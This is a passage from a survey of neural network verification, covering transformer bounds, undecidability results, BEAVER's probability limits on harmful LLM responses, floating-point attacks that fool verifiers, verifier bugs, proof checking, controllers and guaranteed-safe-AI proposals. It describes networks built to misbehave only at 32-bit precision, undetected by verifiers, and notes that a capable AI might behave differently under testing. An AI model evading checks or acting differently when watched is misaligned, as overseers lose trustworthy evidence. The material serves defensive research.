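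Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey proposed formal feature attribution in 2023. It scores each feature by the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it, without using Shapley's formula. In the vote of three equal trees at (1, 1, 1), each feature belongs to two of the three reasons and scores 2/3. At (1, 1, 0), the scores are 1, 1 and 0. The table compares the methods on the four-feature model.

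| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −1/8 | −1/3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Repaired Shapley score | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Share of minimal sufficient reasons | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

A feature's share does not account for how many features each reason contains. In the earlier vote where the first tree counts double, the minimal sufficient reasons are {x1} and {x2, x3}, so all three features have a share of 1/2, even though x1 is sufficient by itself. The repaired Shapley scores are 2/3 for x1 and 1/6 each for x2 and x3.

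Computing the shares exactly generally means listing every minimal sufficient reason. In the vote of 101 trees, each feature's share is 51/101 by symmetry, but there are too many reasons for any program to list. The usual approximation is to stop early and use the reasons found so far. With three equal trees, a program that stopped after finding {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} would report shares of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 for x1, x2 and x3, instead of 2/3 each.

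## Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are much harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 queries about them. For language models with billions of parameters, researchers prove other kinds of claims, such as a limit on how likely the model is to give a toxic answer to a particular prompt.

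### Products, softmax and normalization

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors, one for each image patch or token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. For each i, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at i is the weighted average of all the values.

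A ReLU network multiplies quantities that depend on the input only by fixed weights, but attention computes dot products between vectors that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) names these dot products as a main reason transformers are so difficult to verify.

Suppose one entry q of a query and one entry k of a key each lie between 1 and 3. Their product lies between 1 and 9, so two ranges of width 2 produce one of width 8. Linear bounds on the product are

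q + k − 1 ≤ qk ≤ q + 3k − 3.

Each is off by up to 4, the product of the two widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the worst error, whereas doubling the input width of a ReLU only doubles it.

Another valid lower bound is 3q + 3k − 9, and any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid. A verifier can adjust the weighting to tighten a proof, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for these products.

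An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. If each vector has 64 entries between 0.9 and 1.1, every product of two entries lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the score lies between 6.48 and 9.68. Softmax then raises e to the power of the score, so an uncertainty of 10% in each entry lets the exponential vary by a factor of about 25.

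Softmax also loses precision if a verifier bounds its parts separately. With two positions, the first weight is

e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2).

If both scores lie between 0 and 1, bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range from 0.18 to 1.36 for each weight, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + e^(s2 − s1)) gives the exact range, 0.27 to 0.73. Averaging the values with these weights loses more precision. If both values equal 10, their weighted average is always 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 5.4 to 14.6 because it doesn't use the fact that the weights add up to 1.

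Most transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Dividing a number between 1 and 2 by a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 can give anything from 1 to 20.

### Text as input and output

The distance ε has no direct meaning for text, because a token cannot change by a small amount. One alternative is to let synonyms replace words. If each of 20 words has five synonyms, there are 6^20 possible texts, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A verifier can check them all at once by enclosing the vectors for each word and its synonyms in one set per word. But each set also contains many vectors that belong to no word, and these can make the proof fail. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes for such proofs, including proofs of fairness.

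Inserting or deleting a word is harder to handle than substituting one because it shifts the position of every later word. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) write in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* that earlier techniques either handled only changes that preserve length, such as word substitutions, or worked only on recursive models. Their method, ARC-Tran, verifies decoder-only transformers, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, against arbitrary sets of changes.

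Language models also have far more possible outputs to verify. A digit classifier has nine incorrect classes for each input, but GPT-2 (2019) chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. It then adds the token to its input and runs again, so a proof about the first token does not cover the second. There are about 10^150 possible responses of 32 tokens. Language models also usually choose tokens at random according to the probabilities they compute. Almost any response is therefore possible, so it is more useful to ask how probable the bad ones are.

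### Questions that no program can answer

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies one of the simplest verification queries about a transformer, which is whether it accepts any text at all. The paper considers encoders, which read a text and output a number, and counts a text as accepted if the number is 1. More complicated queries include this one as a special case, so they are at least as hard. For example, checking whether a set of suspicious words guarantees rejection by a spam filter means checking whether the filter accepts any text that contains them all.

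For one class of encoders, the question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class. These encoders use hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and they compute scores by applying a small ReLU network to a dot product. Each position also receives its number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.

The proof uses a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles can fill a region so that neighbouring tiles match. A text can list the tiles row by row, and the encoder can use attention to compare each tile with its neighbours and accept only valid tilings. Because the text can be arbitrarily long, a program that could always determine whether the encoder accepts some text would also solve the tiling problem, which no program can do.

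Restricting the encoder or the text can make the question decidable, but not easy:

| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length | still undecidable |
| Texts of at most n tokens | decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Numbers with a fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | decidable in NEXPTIME |
| Numbers with a fixed number of bits, any position codes | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

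In the second row, the result depends on how the limit n counts toward the size of the query. A limit of a million tokens has only seven digits, but a counterexample may be a million tokens long. If only the digits count, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can take exponential time to check. If a limit of n counts as size n, the problem is NP-complete.

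This result is stronger than the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, because no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem even if P = NP. Both results, however, concern the worst case.

Deployed language models compute with a fixed number of bits and usually have a maximum input length, so the undecidability results do not apply to them, because one could in principle try every text. None of these results rules out sound but incomplete verifiers, and Sälzer and colleagues note that all the transformer verifiers they know of are incomplete.

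### From vision transformers to GPT-2

α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the benchmark, made the competition's two vision transformers shallow and narrow enough to verify. One has two layers and divides each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is linear after training because it divides by a fixed number. The two networks classify 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

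*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to two much larger networks, BERT-tiny, a two-layer sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and the full 12-layer GPT-2, with 124 million. For GPT-2, the goal is to prove that the most likely next token stays the same for all inputs within a small radius ε. The method uses derivatives of the network's outputs, which are intractable to compute for the whole vocabulary, so it builds its zonotope for a limited number of tokens.

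With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. Raising the factor to 2 lowered the share to 40% but eliminated the false certificates that had appeared in tests, with none among 450 combinations of sample and radius for the two models. But the safety factor comes from experiments, not a proof, so the method is not strictly sound. A shift of 0.002 in the vectors also may not correspond to any change of words.

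Other recent work uses sound set-based methods for language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies them with CORA, a zonotope-based tool that came sixth in the competition. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, which Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team proposed in September 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Liu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

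### Claims other than robustness

Researchers have also proved claims that do not require bounding a large transformer over a whole region of inputs. The table compares four of these claims.

| Claim | Largest model | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's accuracy is at least b | 8,320 parameters | all inputs to a toy task, on average |
| A part of the network behaves like the whole | small image classifiers | all inputs near chosen images |
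| A response has a property with probability between two limits | 70 billion parameters | one prompt, short responses |
| A certain share of prompts gives bad responses | any size | a chosen distribution of prompts, with a stated confidence |

### Accuracy bounds from a known mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head, vectors of 32 entries and no layer normalization.

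Each proof gives a number b and guarantees that

average accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b.

The model has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the simplest proof runs the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer. In the input (39, 40, 39, 39), the 40 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 39s together. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

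A shorter proof uses this structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (5, 12, 40, 20), it checks sequences made from 40, 20 and either 5 or 12. This reduces the number of cases from 64^4 to roughly 64^3, and the proof can treat the parts of the network separately instead of running it on each sequence. Still shorter proofs rely more on the mechanism and check even less:

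| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path around attention | 2 million | 61.0% |

The guarantees weaken because the description of the mechanism leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way, although in the real network they mostly don't. With a cruder bound on them, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues call these irregularities "structureless" errors and identify their build-up across components as the main obstacle to verifying larger models. A network with many layers would have many more places for them to accumulate.

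The 95.3% bound also does not identify which inputs the model gets wrong, and it applies only when all inputs are equally likely. For now, the method may be more useful for testing explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a more faithful explanation of the mechanism leads to a tighter bound and a shorter proof, so the proof can be used to measure how good the explanation is. Two later groups have built on the method.

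### Circuits that provably match the network

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test one, they usually replace the activations (outputs) of all other components with constants, such as zero, and check whether the network's output on some examples hardly changes. This replacement is called patching.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the match over whole regions instead. If G is the full network and C the circuit with everything else patched, the guarantee is

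‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within distance ε of the chosen samples.

In the running example, the second neuron's sum is −0.5 at the sample (0.5, 1). The circuit that contains only the first neuron matches the network exactly at this sample. Within radius 0.2, the second neuron's sum stays negative, so the match is still exact. Within radius 0.3, the sum can reach 0.1, so the circuit meets a tolerance of δ = 0.1 but not 0.05.

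Hadad and colleagues check this with an ordinary verifier by joining the network and a copy of its circuit into one network with a shared input, then bounding the difference between their outputs. They remove components one at a time, much as the loop for sufficient reasons frees features. The table compares this method with the same loop testing only sampled inputs. The components are neurons for digits and convolutional filters for the others.

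| Images | Components kept, sampling | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Components kept, proof | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The provable circuits had at most about three more components on average.

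A second guarantee requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's for any values that the patched components could take on inputs in a region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages met this requirement. Finding circuits that provably meet it took up to 90 minutes on average, for CIFAR-10.

Removing components one at a time may not find a minimal circuit. Suppose three components output x2, x1 and x1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the first component is enough. But removing only one copy changes the output, so the loop keeps all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit has to meet both guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and any combination of reachable activations is itself reachable, because adding components to a valid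 circuit then never makes it invalid. With this property, a search based on hitting sets can also find the smallest circuit, as it does for sufficient reasons.

These experiments used the verifier α,β-CROWN on small image classifiers, so the limits on verifying transformers apply here too. The guarantee covers only the circuit's output, not whether a researcher's description of what the circuit does is correct.

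### The probability of a bad response

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, prove limits on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt has a certain property. A separate program, called the oracle, decides whether each complete response has it. The exact probability is

P = sum of μ(s) over all responses s that the oracle accepts,

where μ(s), the probability of the response s, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

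BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses and always continues from the most probable unfinished one. Each step needs one run of the model, which gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a response can start with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, BEAVER extends A first.

1. BEAVER first extends A. The response ends there with probability 0.8, so the complete response "A" has probability 0.56. The oracle accepts it, and P is at least 0.56.
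2. Next it extends B, which ends there with probability 0.9. The complete response "B" has probability 0.18. The oracle rejects it, so P is at most 0.82.

The unexplored responses have a total probability of 0.26, which is the gap between the two limits. The limits are sound after every step. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer runs to resolve every response above a given probability.

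They call a prompt "risky" if P is below 0.9, meaning the model violates the property more than 10% of the time, and "safe" otherwise. In the example, the prompt is provably risky after three runs, counting the one that gave the first token's probabilities. If the two limits lie on either side of 0.9, the prompt remains "open". The table shows the results for 300 prompts per task, with responses of up to 32 tokens.

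| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The prompts combine difficult requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the high numbers of risky prompts do not reflect ordinary use. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on average. A simpler method, also sound, draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. It proved only 52 prompts risky for Gemma on the toxicity task, compared with BEAVER's 281. Repeated responses do not tighten its bounds, and each new response requires running the model once per token.

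BEAVER can handle models with 70 billion parameters, about 560 times as many as GPT-2, because it does not bound the values inside the network. It runs the model on one exact prompt, so there are no products of uncertain values to bound. The result therefore does not cover even a slightly reworded prompt. The number of runs depends on how many partial responses are reasonably probable, which grows quickly with response length. Many tasks need answers far longer than 32 tokens.

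The guarantee also depends on the oracle, which for toxicity is another neural network, so BEAVER's limits apply to what that network classifies as toxic. The limits hold only if the model chooses tokens using its unmodified probabilities, which many applications adjust. Because the method needs access to these probabilities, outsiders can use it on open-weight models like the five above, but only the developers can use it on models available solely through an online service. None of the five is a frontier model by the standards of late 2026.

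### Statistical certificates

A random sample of prompts can support a claim about a much larger set. In 2024, Chaudhary and co-authors published statistical certificates based on such samples for bias and for how well language models understand and use knowledge. Each certificate gives an upper limit, with a confidence of, say, 95%, on the share of bad responses to prompts from a specified distribution. For example, if none of 300 independent responses is biased, the true share of biased responses is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. Like conformal guarantees, these certificates work for models of any size but offer little protection against someone who searches for the rare failures. They require only the model's responses, so they also work for models behind an online service.

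Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two approaches by sampling prompts and running BEAVER on each. In their privacy test, a model must not reveal e-mail addresses from a leaked collection. For each of the five models, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the test's prompts are risky. The only statistical uncertainty comes from sampling, because BEAVER proves the result for each prompt.

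They also sampled chains of reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer, and used BEAVER to bound the probability of a bad answer after each chain. In the insecure-code task, many chains contained draft code that passed the oracle's check. For 22% of these chains from one model and 49% from another, the final answer was still provably risky, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

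## What a proof leaves out

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical description of a network, but its users care about a program running on a particular machine, often as one part of a car or an aircraft. The proof can be of little use if the machine rounds numbers differently from the description, if the verifier has a bug, or if the property covers too little of the danger the users had in mind.

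### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. Deployed networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, and round the result of every operation. At this precision 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0. With 64-bit numbers it gives 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 at either precision.

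Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding error to build an attack. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and connected it so that the network gives wrong answers when the result is 0. The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit ones, because 2^24 + 1 is rounded to 2^24. The altered classifier was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit ones, so a verifier that computes with 64-bit numbers cannot detect the failure.

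Other versions of the attack detect the order of addition. Suppose a neuron adds up 512 ones, then adds 2^24 and subtracts it. In that order, the result is 512. If the neuron adds 2^24 first and subtracts it last, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Software libraries order the additions for speed, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many inputs the network processes at once. On a GPU, one altered classifier got 0.11% of the images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

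Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, and all eight missed the precision attack and the hardest of the three order attacks. The precision attack is more worrying, because the hardest order attack never took effect in any environment they tried.

These verifiers do allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the bounds contain the exact real-number result. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the bounds to contain every result the deployed program can produce. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed in one order of operations can miss results computed in another. If the deployed program always uses the same known order and precision, bound propagation that follows the same steps is practically sound. Otherwise the verifier has to find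 the worst order, which they suspect is NP-hard.

Someone has to build such a network on purpose, which leaves open how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes rounding discrepancies as large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown how to exploit them. A complete verifier can certify an input up to the exact robustness radius, which leaves no margin for rounding. Lipschitz certificates are more conservative, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether that extra margin is enough to protect them.

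Murray attacked a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. On the certifier's three original image classifiers, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the radii people use in practice, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found none.

He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius, at least 24 of them falsely. The same trick produced at least 204 false certificates (2.5% of the total) for clothing images and 370 (7.9%)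 for CIFAR-10. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern when the weights come from somebody the user doesn't trust.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's remedy is to keep the constant and add a separate allowance for rounding. In outline, the certificate requires

lead of the top class > L·ε + D,

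where L limits how fast the lead can change and D limits how far rounding can distort it anywhere within the radius. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input and loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. ERAN's GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers in its standard form.

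Murray's theory covers fully connected networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, involve no rounding. A more general solution would be to verify the deployed code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not contain enough detail for this, so the few existing studies verify an implementation in a language such as C.

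### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers of VNN-COMP had found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, although running the network once should be enough to check a counterexample. The organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples missing by up to a millionth, and the rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place.

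The choice of tolerance had a much larger effect on the count of wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues list 55 wrong or unsupported answers for the verifier SobolBox with no tolerance and 437 with the small one. The increase came from 382 proofs that were accepted with no tolerance but contradicted by counterexamples accepted with the small one.

Ladner and colleagues explain that tolerances can change the problem, so that a proof and a counterexample both seem correct. Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified set. Its output, computed with a fixed version of the reference software, may fall short of a violation by up to 10^−4.

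In the running example, it is true that y stays below 2.00005. The input (1.0001, 0) gives 2.0002, but the rule rejects it because it lies just outside the square. The input (1, 0) is allowed and gives 2, which is 0.00005 short of violating the property. A tool that submitted this input as a counterexample would get full points, but the organisers would not use it to penalise a tool that had proved the property, so both tools would score even though only the second is right. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise.

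### Verifiers with bugs

In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate, an unfinished prototype, gave 955. These counts combine false proofs with unsupported claims that a property is false. The unsupported claims do little harm, because anyone can run the network on the proposed input, but a false proof is dangerous and can easily go unnoticed.

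In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every query about a set of vision transformers, and no participant had a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found the results unsound because of problems with an external solver, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

SoundnessBench tests for such errors with queries that are known to be false. For each query, Zhou and colleagues choose a random point near the edge of the permitted region, then train the network to misclassify it by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They then run much stronger attacks and keep only the counterexamples that these fail to find. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies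 correctly.

The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools used the same library for computing bounds, which incorrectly treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, because both gave the same wrong results. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's 2023 version "proved" 29 of 30 false properties of three other networks, two of them transformers, and the exact cause is still unknown.

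PyRAT made no such mistake on the networks it could handle. But passing this test doesn't prove that a verifier is correct, and the test networks have at most 75 inputs.

### Proofs that another program can check

It is safer to have the verifier output its proof and a much simpler program check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to do this in Marabou. The proof is a tree that branches at each split, and each leaf has a list of multipliers showing that its case contains no counterexample.

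To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, one leaf covers the case where both neurons are on. A counterexample there would have to satisfy y > 2.5 and three equations:

z1 = x1 + x2,

z2 = x1 − x2,

y = z1 + z2.

Adding the equations gives y = 2·x1. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The certificate for this leaf is the list (1, 1, 1), meaning that each equation is used once. The checker adds the equations, inserts the limits and confirms the contradiction. It also confirms that the splits cover every case, and neither check requires a search.

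The developers tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou proved 113. The proofs had 1.46 million leaves, and the check failed on 77 leaves across 16 queries. An SMT solver with exact arithmetic then settled each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, confirming Marabou's conclusions despite the flawed proofs. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. This somewhat understates the slowdown, because the tests switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proof steps. The proofs also omitted the initial simplification of each query.

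Proofs can become very large because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). No proof format can avoid this for all networks unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. But many of the facts recorded in proofs are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes them, which makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. Removing them makes verification take 7% to 20% longer.

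The user still has to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can therefore affect the checker as well. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents an alternative checker for the same proofs, written in a theorem prover that can also prove the checker correct.

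All of this was built around Marabou, but the fastest verifiers work differently. In 2025, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer proposed a proof format for any verifier that splits on neurons. It records the tree of on/off decisions, and a separate checker confirms the property in each leaf. They tested it on 400 queries about 16 networks. In the 2026 competition, a tool could still earn points for a proof by reporting a single word, though Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

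### Properties that compare two runs

Local robustness concerns only the neighbourhoods of chosen samples, and proving it does not show that the predictions are correct. For example, a network that answers "low" for every input is perfectly robust, even around samples where "low" is the wrong answer.

More informative properties often involve several runs or several networks. The competition's query format can express these as of VNN-LIB 2.0, so a user can now ask whether a compressed network always stays close to the original, or whether raising x1 ever lowers the output. In the running example it never does, because both sums rise with x1. The old format also lacked a precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. The new version defines the grammar precisely, gives every quantity a type and allows nonlinear expressions.

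Global robustness is another such property. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for a numeric output f as

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in the input region with distance at most ε.

Unlike local robustness, this has no fixed sample. Both inputs can move through the entire region, so nearly every neuron is unstable.

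In the running example, two inputs at most 0.1 apart never differ by more than 0.2 in their outputs. How close a verifier gets to 0.2 depends on what it keeps track of:

- If it bounds the two runs separately, each output lies between 0 and 2, so the difference could be as large as 2.
- If it instead bounds the difference at each neuron, each sum changes by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4.
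- Linear bounds on these differences lower the limit to 0.3.
- Splitting on whether each sum rises or falls between the two inputs gives 0.2, the exact answer.

Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, takes the last of these approaches. On 817 problems about ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it solved more problems in less time than methods that split ordinary neurons. SABRE is incomplete because knowing that a neuron's input rose is not enough to determine how much its output rose.

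### Controllers in a loop

A network that steers a vehicle makes many decisions, and each one affects the inputs to the next. Proving something about a single decision, as in the ACAS Xu queries, leaves open what happens over a whole encounter. Closed-loop verification covers the network together with the equations of the system that it controls. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step as

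next state = state + (F(state) + B·u(state) + disturbance)·δ,

where u is the network, F describes how the system moves by itself, B describes the effect of the controls and δ is the length of the step. An "avoid" property requires that no permitted starting state ever leads to an unsafe one. A "reach" property requires every starting state to lead to the goal in time.

The networks in this field are tiny. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition in which four tools were applied to 12 benchmarks. Three of them are typical:

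| System | Controller | Requirement | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | reach a target region within 5 s | 10 |
| Simple model of a car | 1 layer of 500 neurons | reach a target position, direction and speed within 10 s | 50 |

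This is difficult because fifty decisions amount to fifty copies of the network in a row, with nonlinear equations of motion between them, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over into the next. To keep this manageable, the benchmarks use very small starting regions. The model car's starting position, for example, varies by only 0.05 in each direction.

Some tools analyse the network and the equations of motion separately, which loses information about how the two depend on each other. Others encode both for a mixed-integer solver, which doesn't work for large networks. Akinwande and colleagues' CLIPPER instead encloses the equations of motion between linear bounds, as CROWN does with a ReLU, and joins all the time steps into one graph. Branch and bound can then split either a neuron or the range of a physical quantity such as speed. They report significant improvements over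 earlier tools.

A safety certificate, a function that marks certain states as safe, can sometimes avoid the repetition. If no marked state breaks the rules and every marked state leads only to marked states, then a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever, and the proof has to examine only one step. The competition's cersyve benchmark checks such certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each query covers the whole bounded state space, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN left at most one of the queries unsettled.

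### What aviation regulators want from a proof

Such proofs suit aviation because manufacturers already have to show regulators why their software is safe. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *ForMuLA*, a report on formal methods for machine learning. Its case study is a small network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor data. The properties to verify include stability (small sensor errors change the estimate only slightly) and monotonicity (signs of more wear do not lengthen the estimate). Collins turned the case study into a benchmark for the verification competition.

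*ForMuLA* treats proof as one kind of evidence. A proof can support a claim about stability over a defined range of conditions, but someone must also show that the range matches what the aircraft will encounter and that the training data represent it. EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and expects evidence about both. This addresses the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed rules on AI trustworthiness for consultation.

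This role is modest and probably realistic. The networks are small, the inputs are physical quantities with known limits, and engineers can write down what the output should do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to the most powerful AI systems. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). One of them is Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex and CLIPPER. Their case rests on five premises:

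1. Testing is not enough for AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic, because it can miss rare failures and a capable system might behave differently during a test.
2. People can build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
3. They can write a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
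4. A verifier can then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.
5. AI can do much of the work of building models and finding proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI that found a proof, because a simple program can check it.

The cruise-control benchmark is a small version of this proposal. The equations for the two cars are the world model, the minimum distance is the specification, and the closed-loop tool is the verifier. A powerful AI could design a small controller or write a program, and people would deploy only the product that comes with a proof. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on verifying the internals of a huge network, which is far beyond current methods for transformers.

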